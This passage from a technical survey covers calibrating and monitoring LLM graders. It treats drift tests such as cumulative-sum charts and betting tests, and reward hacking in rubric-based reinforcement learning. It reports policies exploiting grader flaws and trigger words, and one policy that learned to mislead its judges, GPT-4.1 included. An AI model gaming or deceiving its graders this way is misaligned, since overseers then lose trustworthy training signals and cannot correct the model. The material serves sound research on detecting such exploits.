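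The guarantee limits the average disagreement over all accepted verdicts, so it gives little protection against a rare kind of error. If 95 percent of the work deserves to pass, a grader that confidently passes everything meets a 90 percent agreement target without catching one inflated grade. An operator worried about inflation should calibrate on passes alone and limit the share of them that people would reject. That limit has to be well below the grader's initial share of bad passes, or the trigger will have little or no effect.

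### When the items change

The guarantee assumes that new items come from the same source as the labelled ones. Jung and colleagues tested a mild violation by calibrating on answers from one group of chatbots and judging answers from another. The method still met its target in more than 90 percent of splits, but it judged fewer comparisons. At a target of 85 percent, it judged 55.4 percent of them instead of 63.2 percent. They did not change the questions or the way people labelled them.

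Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested a harsher change by applying thresholds calibrated on one dataset to another. The thresholds missed a 10 percent error target in 14 of 16 transfers. The tasks were extracting names from text and answering factual questions, not grading, but the thresholds were set in a similar way.

Part of the explanation is simple arithmetic. Suppose a model is wrong on a share μ of items and may be wrong on at most α of those it accepts. Even if every item it withholds is one it would have got wrong, it must withhold at least

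$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

If a model is wrong on 24 percent of items, it must withhold at least 16 percent or so to reach a 10 percent error rate on the rest. On Kotte's new datasets, the models were wrong on 40 to 84 percent of items, so they needed to withhold at least a third and sometimes more than four-fifths. A threshold set on easier work accepts far too many items on datasets like these.

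Kotte tried adjusting the threshold as results came in, at seven different speeds, but none helped. The adjustments used only results from items the model had accepted. Kotte proved that no method with such limited feedback can guarantee the error rate under every possible change while still accepting some items. A monitor that also received the correct answers to withheld items met the target on all 16 transfers. For a grader, this means sending people a random sample of all work, including work that didn't set off the trigger.

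A change in writing style alone can make a confidence threshold less reliable. On one benchmark, Li and colleagues found that among verdicts with at least 90 percent confidence, Jev's error rate was 1.5 percent when the better answer was more elaborately written and 7.9 percent when the worse answer was. If students or models learn to write polished wrong answers, a threshold set earlier will let more of them through. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests tracking the calibrated thresholds over a moving window and recalibrating when they drift, which takes little effort once the labels exist.

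### A school product with too many alarms

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the effects of a badly placed threshold at MagicSchool, which sells AI tools for lesson planning, writing feedback and tutoring. The company handles millions of messages from teachers and students each month. A separate system moderates conversations as they happen, and the graders run afterwards to check for faults that the company should fix, such as a mishandled sign of distress, a false claim or a response that breaks off. Each grader checks for one kind of fault, and a fail verdict sends the response to an analyst.

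The graders failed far too much good work. When a second model re-examined 140,000 failures from six months of use, it confirmed only 6 percent of them. A vendor's upgrade to the model behind the factual-accuracy grader once cut that grader's pass rate from 97 to 11 percent in a day, and staff spent considerable time establishing that the product hadn't changed.

The team made three changes to 21 graders.

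- **Repeated runs.** Most graders now judge a response up to three, four or five times with the same model and rubric, and alert an analyst only if every run fails it. The first pass ends the process, so most responses still need about one call. Split verdicts go into a lower-priority record.
- **A model for each grader.** Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally suited judgments of tone and teaching, while GPT-5.4 suited checks of mathematics and structure.
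- **Softer rubrics.** Depending on the grader, the new text requires a fault to be unambiguous, or to dominate the response, or it stops a single item on a checklist from causing a failure.

Before the flattery rubric was softened, three phrases of praise in a short span could fail a response, even one that also gave specific corrections. The new version fails a response only if it contains at least five such phrases and the praise visibly crowds out the teaching. If the grader has to search sentence by sentence to find five, the response passes.

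To measure the effect, the team ran the graders on 2,482 synthetic test cases designed to be difficult.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were right | 24 | 43 |
| Precision | 0.6% | 48.9% |

The new system greatly reduced the analysts' workload, but it may perform worse on new cases because the team used the same cases to choose the settings and to report the results. The count of 24 correct old flags may also be too low, since the team checked the old flags partly with fixed rules and the new ones entirely by hand. Even with 100 correct flags, though, the old precision would be only 2.5 percent. More important, 30 of the 43 correct new flags came from the two graders that look for cut-off or malformed responses. The other 19 graders were right on 13 of 58 flags, or 22 percent. The team left out five more graders, which check whether a response follows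 all its instructions, because they still raised too many alarms.

The study doesn't properly separate the effects of the number of runs, the rubric and the choice of model. Going from one run to three, with nothing else changed, cut the flags from three of the most important graders by about 40 percent on average. Five graders still use a single run, so their gains came entirely from the rubric and the choice of model. Rohlfs and colleagues think the rubrics mattered most.

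### What a set of severe failures can't show

Any grader can avoid false alarms by never flagging anything, so the team also built 570 synthetic responses with severe failures. In one, a student writes "I'm thinking about hurting myself" in the middle of an essay, and the AI comments only on the essay. Before the changes, individual graders caught between 73 and 100 percent of the severe cases meant for them, and afterward every grader caught all of them.

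These results are reassuring about blatant failures, but the samples are small, with between 12 and 79 cases per grader. Catching 12 out of 12 is compatible with a true detection rate as low as 73.5 percent, and catching 79 out of 79 with one as low as 95.4 percent.

The test cases show almost nothing about how well the graders catch moderate failures. The team dropped every borderline case and kept the rest only if several language models also agreed that they were failures, which favors failures that models can easily detect. Under the softer rubrics, graders should pass anything that is a matter of judgment, and the rule on repeated runs also makes moderate failures harder to catch. Suppose a single run fails a blatantly bad response 99 percent of the time and a moderately bad one 70 percent of the time. If the runs are independent, five in a row will fail the blatant case 95 percent of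 the time but the moderate one only 17 percent. Real runs of one model tend to repeat each other, so the loss is probably smaller, but a test made up of blatant cases wouldn't detect it.

Sonnet 4.5 wrote all the responses in the larger set of test cases and is also the model behind 12 of the 21 graders. It may have missed faults in its own responses that another model or a person would have caught.

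The team could measure the missing quantity by writing failures at several levels of severity and having people rate them, without first using models to decide whether they count as failures. It could also have people read a random sample of passed responses from live use, though this sample must be large when failures are rare. According to *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, finding no errors in *n* independent items puts a 95 percent upper limit of about 3/*n* on the error rate. A clean sample of 300 responses would still allow a failure rate of 1 percent, or 10,000 failures per million messages. Showing that the rate is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean responses.

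Rohlfs and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They accept missed errors because the graders only help staff decide what to fix, and they say the same rule would be wrong for front-line moderation. By the cost rule, that is reasonable as long as missing a moderate failure does little harm, which is usually not the case for a grader that decides whether students pass.

### How many items an alarm on a whole grader needs

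An alarm on a whole grader compares an average gap with a threshold, so the sample size matters as much as the threshold. Suppose a sound grader has an average signed gap of zero, and the gaps on single items have a standard deviation σ. The average over *n* items then has a standard error of σ/√*n*. To limit false alarms to 5 percent, the operator sets the threshold at 1.645 standard errors above zero. To detect a true gap of *d* with 80 percent probability, *d* must lie another 0.842 standard errors above the threshold. Solving for *n* gives

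$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\,\sigma}{d}\right)^2.$$

If the standard deviation is 1 point, detecting an average inflation of 0.3 points takes about 69 items. Detecting 0.1 points takes about 619, because inflation one-third the size needs nine times the sample. An operator should therefore decide how much inflation would matter before choosing a sample size. A weekly check of 25 items can reliably detect inflation of 0.5 points but will usually miss inflation of 0.2 points.

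These figures are for a single test. An operator who tests a fresh sample every week at the 5 percent level has about a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95^52).

The simplest remedy is to divide the 5 percent among the 52 tests. This limits false alarms, but it raises the threshold for each test to about 3.1 standard errors and the sample needed to detect a 0.3-point gap from 69 to about 173 a week. Each test also uses only its own week's data, so a gap that is slightly too high every week may never trigger an alarm.

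### Cumulative-sum charts

A cumulative-sum chart adds up small deviations. The statistician E. S. Page proposed it in 1954 for industrial inspection. Let $g_t$ be the average signed gap in week *t*. The running total is

$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + g_t - k),$$

and the alarm sounds when it exceeds a limit *h*. The allowance *k* is usually half the shift that the operator wants to detect. It pulls the total back towards zero while the grader is sound, and the total never falls below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit that hides a later problem.

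The table shows an invented case with 25 items a week, *k* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.8. A separate weekly test at the 5 percent level would raise an alarm at a gap of 0.33.

| Week | Average gap | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.85 |

The ordinary weekly test would not have raised an alarm in any single week, but the chart raises one in week 7. If the weekly averages follow a bell curve, these settings produce a false alarm about once in 340 weeks, compared with once in 20 for the weekly test. Detecting a steady inflation of 0.2 points takes about eight weeks on average. Raising *h* makes false alarms rarer but detection slower, so the trade-off is between false alarms and delay instead of false alarms and missed errors.

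Several recent works recommend such charts for model graders, but few test them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) suggests running one on a fixed anchor set. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed models in general as this kind of problem. Abou Mrad and colleagues propose charting how often clinicians disagree with a model judge on audited cases, adjusted for case difficulty. Charts of this type already track surgeons' results.

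### Tests that stay valid at any time

Many dashboards test the latest scores again whenever a new one arrives, which produces more false alarms than testing weekly. *Who Drifted* simulated this approach by repeating an ordinary test at the 5 percent level on a moving window of anchor scores. The test raised a false alarm in 75 percent of simulated runs on chatbot answers and 67 percent on summaries, although nothing had changed in any of them.

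The paper's own remedy is a test that an operator can inspect as often as they like. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the grader hasn't changed. Suppose a grader used to pass 20 percent of a set of bad anchor answers. The tester starts with 1 unit of money and has the grader score a randomly chosen anchor. If the grader passes it, the money is multiplied by 1.8, and if the grader fails it, by 0.8. For an unchanged grader the bet is fair, because

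$$0.2 \times 1.8 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 1.$$

The tester can't expect to make money on a fair game, no matter when they stop. If the money had more than a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units, the tester could profit on average by stopping there. So an alarm set at 20 units has at most a 5 percent chance of ever going off falsely, however many anchors the grader scores. If the grader starts passing half of the bad anchors, the money grows by about 20 percent per anchor and reaches 20 units after roughly 16 anchors. If the false-pass rate rises only to 30 percent, the same bets take about 150 anchors to get there.

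Statisticians call the running total an e-process. The system in *Who Drifted* bets on the difference between the grader's score and the human label. It bets in both directions for each rubric criterion and adjusts its bet sizes as it goes. The table compares this method with the repeated test and with a cumulative-sum method called Page–Hinkley. Each entry gives the result for chatbot answers, then for summaries, across 60 runs. The anchor set had 200 items, and the grader re-scored one anchor item for every five live items.

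| Method | False alarms with no change | Alarms after a switch to a more lenient model | Alarms after a switch to a stricter prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated test at 5% | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% |
| Betting test | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% |

The repeated test looks fairly sensitive, but in 16 of the 60 chatbot runs and 10 of the summary runs it raised an alarm before the change had happened. Page–Hinkley kept false alarms rare but mostly missed the lenient model, which is the change that matters most for inflation. It also needed 60 extra runs without any change to set its limit. These results cover one version of the cumulative-sum method and come from the inventor of a competing method, so they don't show that cumulative sums are unsuitable in general.

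The betting test was slow to detect small shifts. Switching to the lenient model raised scores by at most 7 percent of the scale, and the alarm typically came about 500 live items later. With only 50 anchors, and one re-scored for every 20 live items, the test detected the switch in 7 percent of runs. The test limits false alarms no matter when it is stopped, but this doesn't reduce the evidence it needs to detect a small change.

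An ordinary significance test assumes that auditors fix their sampling plan in advance. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) instead uses e-values because they control false alarms even when auditors choose what to examine next based on what they have already found.

Operators should normally investigate such an alarm before replacing the grader. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that rising disagreement in live audits may come from the grader, the product it grades or a change in the mix of cases. Switching off a grader that blocks unsafe output may also remove a safeguard, so they recommend that operators check the fallback in advance.

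## Disagreement signals when a model is trained on the grader's scores

In reinforcement learning, unlike in an ordinary audit, the work being graded changes in response to the grader. Developers have a model, called the policy, write several answers to each prompt. They score the answers with a grader and adjust the policy so that it writes more answers like the high-scoring ones. If the grader overrates some feature, the policy learns to produce that feature, whether or not its answers get better. Researchers call this reward hacking.

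An error rate measured before training can therefore become misleading even if the grader never changes. Suppose a grader passes 5 percent of ordinary wrong answers but 90 percent of wrong answers that open with a confident summary. If 1 percent of the policy's wrong answers open that way, the false-pass rate is 0.99 × 5 + 0.01 × 90, or about 5.9 percent. If training raises that share to 80 percent, the same grader passes 73 percent of wrong answers. Re-scoring an anchor set wouldn't reveal the problem, so the comparison has to use the policy's latest answers.

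### Proxy reward and gold reward

Researchers usually study this problem with two scores. The proxy reward comes from the training grader, and the gold reward comes from a more trusted judge whose scores the policy never receives. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used this design in 2023. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the proxy reward keeps climbing during training while the gold reward eventually starts to fall.

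A change in the gap between the grader's scores and the gold judge's matters more than the gap's size. A lenient grader might score answers 20 points above the gold judge throughout training. That inflates the reported scores but hardly affects what the policy learns, because common training methods compare answers to the same prompt. If the gap grows from 2 points to 20, the policy is gaining reward for something that doesn't raise the gold judge's scores.

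### One training grader against three frontier models

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this gap criterion by criterion. Each prompt had its own rubric of weighted criteria, such as "Lists at least three symptoms of X." The grader marked each criterion as met or unmet, and the reward was the weight of the met criteria divided by the total weight.

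The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The team trained it on medical prompts and, separately, on science prompts, once with a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) and once with a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 training steps, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the policy's answers to 300 test prompts, using the same rubrics. This panel's grades served as the reference and were never used as rewards.

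Before training, the weak medical grader, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of criteria, and the strong one agreed on 92.1 percent. Gupta and Joshi list GPT-4o-mini's error rates as 10.3 percent for false passes and 6.8 percent for false fails. These are shares of all criteria, since they add up to 100 percent with the 82.9 percent agreement. The untrained policy met only about a quarter of the criteria by weight, so GPT-4o-mini probably passed closer to 14 percent of the criteria that the policy failed to meet.

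The exploitation rate measures how much of the policy's newly gained credit is false. For each criterion *i* at checkpoint *t*, let $N_{i,t}$ be 1 if the training grader credits the criterion now but didn't at the previous checkpoint. Let $X_{i,t}$ be 1 if all three panel models reject it. With $w_i$ as the criterion's weight, the rate is

$$E_t=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,N_{i,t}\,X_{i,t}}{\sum_i w_i\,N_{i,t}}.$$

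Suppose the grader newly credits four criteria weighted 7, 5, 5 and 3, and the whole panel rejects the 3 and one of the 5s. The exploitation rate is then 8/20, or 40 percent.

| Training grader | Medical prompts | Science prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The problem also occurred in larger policies. With the weak medical grader, versions with 14 and 32 billion parameters also started near 39 percent and rose by about 25 points.

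The rate covers only new credits, so 65 percent doesn't mean that most of the final reward was false. In the weak medical run, the panel's score rose from about 0.25 to 0.38 by mid-training, then slipped to 0.36. The policy had improved, then stopped improving while the training grader's scores kept rising. The rate also includes some noise, because the policy writes a new answer at each checkpoint and some criteria will flip from unmet to met by chance.

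Scores on HealthBench, an outside benchmark for which physicians wrote the rubrics and GPT-4.1 graded the responses, suggest that the decline was real. The policy trained with the weak grader rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. The policy trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

Some of the strong grader's apparent false credits may be the panel's mistakes, because the two matched human experts about equally well. Mahmoud and colleagues compared all the graders with medical and science experts on about 3,200 criteria per field, using macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored 79 to 81, GPT-OSS-120B (the strong grader) scored 80, and GPT-4o-mini scored 75 to 76. The team trained each policy only once, so the results don't show how much the curves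 vary between runs.

GPT-5.4 described the cause of each of 53,447 false credits from the two graders, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. In 36 percent of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion that had several requirements. In 35 percent, the grader inferred something the answer didn't state. In the other 29 percent, the grader accepted a related topic or concept instead of the exact claim. The weak grader made about seven times as many of these errors as the other grader, but the mix barely differed between graders or during training. Splitting a criterion that requires both a recommendation and a reason into two might therefore help any grader, though the team didn't test this.

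### A stopping signal from the policy itself

Because running three frontier models at every checkpoint is expensive, Mahmoud and colleagues tested the self-internalization gap, which needs no second grader. It measures how closely the policy's ordinary behaviour matches its behaviour when it is given the rubric.

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 test questions.
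2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives each answer with the rubric in view.
3. Compute the same figure for the same answer with the rubric removed.
4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average over all the answers.

In symbols, if $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token, the gap is

$$\Delta=\overline{\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})-\ell(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})}.$$

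The gap is normally negative. If a typical token has a probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it, the gap is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50, or −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.45, the gap shrinks to −0.11, which means the policy has become more likely to write without the rubric what it would write with it.

The signal works because the policy is much better at following a rubric than at guessing what it contains. On medical prompts, the panel gave the policy 0.75 even before training when it could see the criteria. Without them, its score never rose above 0.38, however long it trained.

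In all four runs, the gap followed the panel's score closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak graders, the gap stopped shrinking in mid-training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training grader's score did not signal this peak, since it was at or near its highest when training ended. In the weak medical runs with three policy sizes, stopping when the gap was smallest would have lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, while training to the end lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gain in quality is modest, but stopping early also saves computing time.

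The self-internalization gap can't reveal a bad rubric, because it measures progress towards meeting the rubric's criteria, whatever they are. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept shrinking until the end, so it gave no reason to stop training, even though judges who didn't see the rubric preferred the untrained policy.

### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare answers from the original and trained policies in that run. The models preferred the trained policy on 85.8 percent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4 percent without it. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

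| Quality | Original policy | Trained policy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The likely explanation is that the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for including things, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting. These criteria carried about 90 percent of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried less than 9 percent. A long answer can meet more criteria, and a few false statements lower its score only slightly. During training, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters, and the number of incorrect claims rose. This evidence is correlational, since the team didn't train a policy on a better-balanced rubric.

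The judges without the rubric were still prompted to count false claims and to rate a short, accurate answer above a longer list with several mistakes. Those priorities are sensible for medical advice, but they probably widened the disagreement. Nobody asked patients or doctors which answers they preferred. On HealthBench questions, the same trained policy lost only 0.24 points overall, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the questions.

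The two comparisons isolate different faults. The grader and the panel use the same rubric, so a growing gap between them suggests that the grader is at fault. If the same models change their preference when they are no longer shown the rubric, the rubric is the more likely cause.

| Grader against panel | With rubric against without | Likely fault | Repair to try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap grows | Mostly agree | The grader misapplies the rubric | A stronger grader or simpler criteria |
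| Gap stays small | Disagree | The rubric leaves out something important | Penalties for errors, padding and irrelevance |
| Gap grows | Disagree | Both | Change the grader, then measure again |
| Gap stays small | Mostly agree | None that these judges can detect | Have people read a sample |

In the medical runs, replacing the weak grader with the strong one cut the loss in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points. The stronger grader seems to have prevented more than half of the loss, and preventing the rest would require a better rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest changing the weights, adding criteria for specific faults, or updating the rubric during training, but they tested none of these.

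### Finding when reward hacking starts

It's hard to test an alarm for reward hacking when nobody knows exactly when the hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known faults in a grader. Their test environment, CHERRL, adds a bonus to an ordinary grader's score:

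$$\text{proxy reward}=\text{clean reward}+0.5\,b.$$

A second judge sets *b* to 1 if the answer contains a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The four features were particular words, a particular format, a warm closing phrase, and the policy's praise of its own answer. The team trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with each feature on two sets of prompts, one for following instructions and one for medicine (HealthBench). The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

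Wang and colleagues date the onset of hacking from two measures. One is the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards. The other is the share of top-scoring answers that contain the feature, as detected by fixed text-matching rules. They smooth both measures over five steps and take the first step at which both have reached their thresholds as the onset. They repeat this with 12 pairs of thresholds, from 0.08 to 0.12 for the reward gap and from 15 to 30 percent for the feature. The most common result is the reference onset, and the earliest and latest give a range.

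Requiring both measures to cross their thresholds together guards against mistakes by the second judge and against innocent uses of the feature. But both measures still track the planted feature. Since each bonus is worth 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means that one answer in five received it. The clean reward doesn't have to fall, so the onset marks when the policy starts using the shortcut, which may be before its answers get worse.

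The team then built a detection agent, a language model that investigates training logs with tools for sampling answers, running calculations and tracking hypotheses. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and proxy scores, but not the clean reward or the planted feature. The table shows results for the best version of the agent.

| Prompts and planted feature | Reference onset (range) | Agent's estimate |
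|---|---|---|
| Medical, warm closing | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Medical, particular words | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Instructions, particular words | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Instructions, format | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Medical, self-praise | 460 (460–466) | 454 |
| Instructions, self-praise | 478 (478–492) | 482 |

Four of the six estimates fell inside the range, and the other two were five and six steps early. The agent's method seems to matter more than the model it uses. A general coding agent using the same model missed the ranges by 80 steps in total, compared with 11 for the first agent. Another coding agent, running on Claude Haiku, raised the alarm 302 steps too early in one run. A simpler monitor that read the policy's reasoning at 16 fixed points failed to detect three of the six cases.

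These figures provide little evidence about false alarms, because the evaluation covered only runs in which hacking occurred. An agent that always reported some suspicious change would have had no misses. The two runs without hacking could have been used as a test, but two runs are far too few to estimate a false-alarm rate. The agent also read completed logs, so it could use later answers to work out when the feature had first spread. An operator deciding during training whether to stop it would not have those later answers.

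The policy found a shortcut sooner when the feature already tended to appear in good answers. The odds that an early answer contained self-praise were about half as high for good answers as for poor ones, and hacking started after step 450 in both self-praise runs. For the two features with onsets at steps 68 and 116, the odds were about equal. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 also brought the onset for particular words on medical prompts forward from step 133 to step 70.

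The damage also varied. Training with the clean reward raised the HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4. With the bonus for self-praise, the score fell to 36.1. With the bonus for a warm closing, it rose only to 43.2, losing most of the benefit of training.

### When the policy fools the reference too

A disagreement signal depends on the reference staying reliable as the policy changes. Liu and colleagues found a case in which it didn't. They used scores from GPT-OSS-120B, the gold judge, to train smaller Qwen3 judges. Some gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first and were trained partly on the gold judge's written reasoning. Each judge then supplied the reward for training other models.

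Policies trained with judges that didn't reason earned nearly the maximum score of 9 from those judges, while the gold judge's scores eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but didn't prevent it. With the reasoning judges, both scores rose together, which would normally be a sign of success.

When Liu and colleagues read the answers, they found that one policy had learned to mislead the judges instead of doing the tasks. It did so in all 100 examples they inspected. The policy also fooled GPT-4.1, which had no part in the training. On a public creative writing benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's output to a baseline model's about 90 percent of the time. The researchers rewrote the gold judge's instructions several times to target the deception, but the judge still missed it.

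No trigger based on the gap between the training judge and the gold judge could have caught this. It is an extreme case of correlated errors, and the way the team trained the judges may have contributed. When reasoning judges learned without the gold judge's written reasoning, the usual gap between the two judges returned. Imitating the gold judge more closely may have taught the training judge the same weaknesses, so a policy that learned to fool one could also fool the other. That can't be the whole explanation, given the result with GPT-4.1. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that judges with similar accuracy before training differed during training, and that judges the policy had never trained against lost accuracy too.

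The one clue in the gold judge's scores was that they rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up. A sudden improvement is a good reason to have a person read some answers, even when every automated judge scores them highly.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

Only some grading errors lead to reward hacking. Gupta and Joshi conclude from their 58 studies that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that the policy can learn to trigger can stop its progress or destroy its abilities.

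Random errors do little harm because, if errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, a correct answer's average score is the grader's true-pass rate and a wrong answer's average score is its false-pass rate.

Many systems train with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the average reward for all answers to a prompt from each answer's reward. The grader's error rates then affect what the policy learns only through Youden's J, the true-pass rate minus the false-pass rate. The policy still learns in the right direction if J is positive, learns nothing if J is zero, and learns to give wrong answers if J is negative.

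In one study in the survey, researchers reversed the rewards for 40 percent of questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8 to 72.0 percent on a mathematics test, compared with the 75.9 percent it reached with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when researchers reversed the rewards for 30 percent of questions.

An exploitable error is different because the policy can make it happen more often. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Egashira and colleagues on arithmetic problems. When the grader passed wrong answers that contained the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6 percent, compared with 85.6 percent under a sound grader. When the trigger was "Certainly", a common opening word, accuracy levelled off at 64.3 percent. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it because the advantage was too small.

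Some grader errors follow a pattern that the policy can't exploit. Faulty software tests that passed bad programs on certain problems raised the training score without affecting accuracy on new problems. A disagreement monitor would still show inflated rewards, but stopping the training wouldn't help. To tell these errors from exploitable ones, an operator needs to check whether the false passes share a feature and whether that feature is becoming more common in the policy's outputs.

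The survey's evidence covers a narrow range of models and tasks despite the number of studies. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and most of the tasks were mathematical.

### How often a trusted check must replace the grader

Besides raising an alarm, a trusted check can supply the reward on some training steps, so that the shortcut earns nothing on those steps. Egashira and colleagues also tested this, as Gupta and Joshi report. Where the policy would otherwise have plateaued, a trusted check every 10 steps was enough for it to recover after a delay. Preventing a collapse took a check every 2 steps, and even then the policy kept producing the trigger.

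The second figure fits the finding that a trigger isn't worth exploiting when it works only half the time. If the trusted check replaces the grader on every tenth step, the shortcut works 90 percent of the time. If it replaces the grader on every second step, the shortcut works only 50 percent of the time, so solving the problem is the better strategy. The right frequency probably depends on how hard the problems are. When the policy can rarely solve them, even a shortcut that works half the time may earn more reward than trying to solve them.

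These were simple arithmetic tasks with a perfect check, so the numbers can't serve as a general schedule for checking. They suggest that if resources allow only occasional checks, those checks may be too rare to stop a severe exploit. Choosing the cases carefully might take less effort than checking more often. In another study in the survey, which used the policy's own majority answer as the reward, trusted labels for 20 percent of the problems prevented collapse when researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

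An operator can also retrain the grader on the exploits it has missed. In one experiment, this reduced the average number of false passes during training from 655 to 42 and prevented all eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search still found short strings that the retrained judges accepted in 9 to 31 percent of cases, so the operator has to keep checking for disagreement after retraining.

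### Screening a grader before training

*Which Loopholes Get Found?*, which Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) published in November, asks whether developers can predict a policy's first exploit before training begins. A grader's false-pass rate for a flaw isn't enough, because the policy may never produce that flaw. Lyu and colleagues multiply the false-pass rate by how often the untrained policy produces the pattern. They call the product its exposure. With 256 answers per training step, the expected number of rewarded exploits per step is

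$$256\times\text{share of answers with the pattern}\times\text{false-pass rate}.$$

Suppose a judge accepts pattern A 61 percent of the time and pattern B 90 percent of the time. If the policy produces A in 2 percent of its answers and B in 0.5 percent, A earns about 3.1 rewards per step and B about 1.2. The formula predicts that the policy will exploit A first, even though the judge is more vulnerable to B.

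The team tested 14 known patterns, such as a lone symbol or a bare claim that the answer is correct, on seven judges. The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, almost never produced these patterns naturally, so the team taught it to produce them at different rates before training it on mathematics. The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first pattern it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. The false-pass rate alone predicted that pattern in 6 of the 12 runs, and how often the policy produced each pattern predicted it in 2.

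A judge's general accuracy was a poor predictor of whether policies would exploit it. One judge was 97.9 percent accurate in tests before training, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from was 93.3 percent accurate, and a policy exploited it in one of the three. The additional training had made the judge better at ordinary grading but more likely to accept some of the patterns.

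Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, which GRPO's scoring helps explain. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. If only one answer in a group of eight passes, it scores about 2.5, but if seven pass, each scores about 0.35. A successful trick therefore has far more influence on training when honest attempts usually fail, so developers should audit the grader on the hardest prompts they plan to use.

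The method depends on a list of known patterns and has so far been tested on one small policy. In three runs without the artificial habits, no exploitation appeared within 300 steps. The method would be harder to apply to the rubric errors that Mahmoud and colleagues found, because a half-met criterion is much harder to detect automatically than a lone symbol. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) also tests whether measurements of a judge before training predict hacking, using measures fixed before a blind test.

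Training still needs to be monitored after screening. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one pattern with a rule, the policy exploited another, and in one of four such runs it was not the pattern they had predicted. In six runs, the policy later exploited a second pattern that the judge accepted more often than the first. Exposure changes as the policy changes, so developers would need to remeasure it on the policy's current answers.

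## Testing the checker against human judgment

The usual way to test a checker is to have people grade some of the same work and count how often the checker agrees with them. Mahmoud and colleagues, for example, compared their three-model panel with medical and science experts. But people make mistakes too, which limits what agreement can show.

Suppose two raters each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 90 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. They are both right on 81 percent of items and both wrong on 1 percent, so they agree on only 82 percent. If one rater is a person and the other an automated checker, the person is wrong in half of the disagreements. Even a perfect checker would agree with this person only 90 percent of the time.

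Human errors distort a checker's measured false-pass rate far more when bad work is rare. Suppose 75 of 1,000 items are bad. A person who is right 90 percent of the time fails about 68 of the bad items and 92 of the good ones. A perfect checker passes those 92 good items, so it appears to have wrongly passed 58 percent of the 160 items the person failed.

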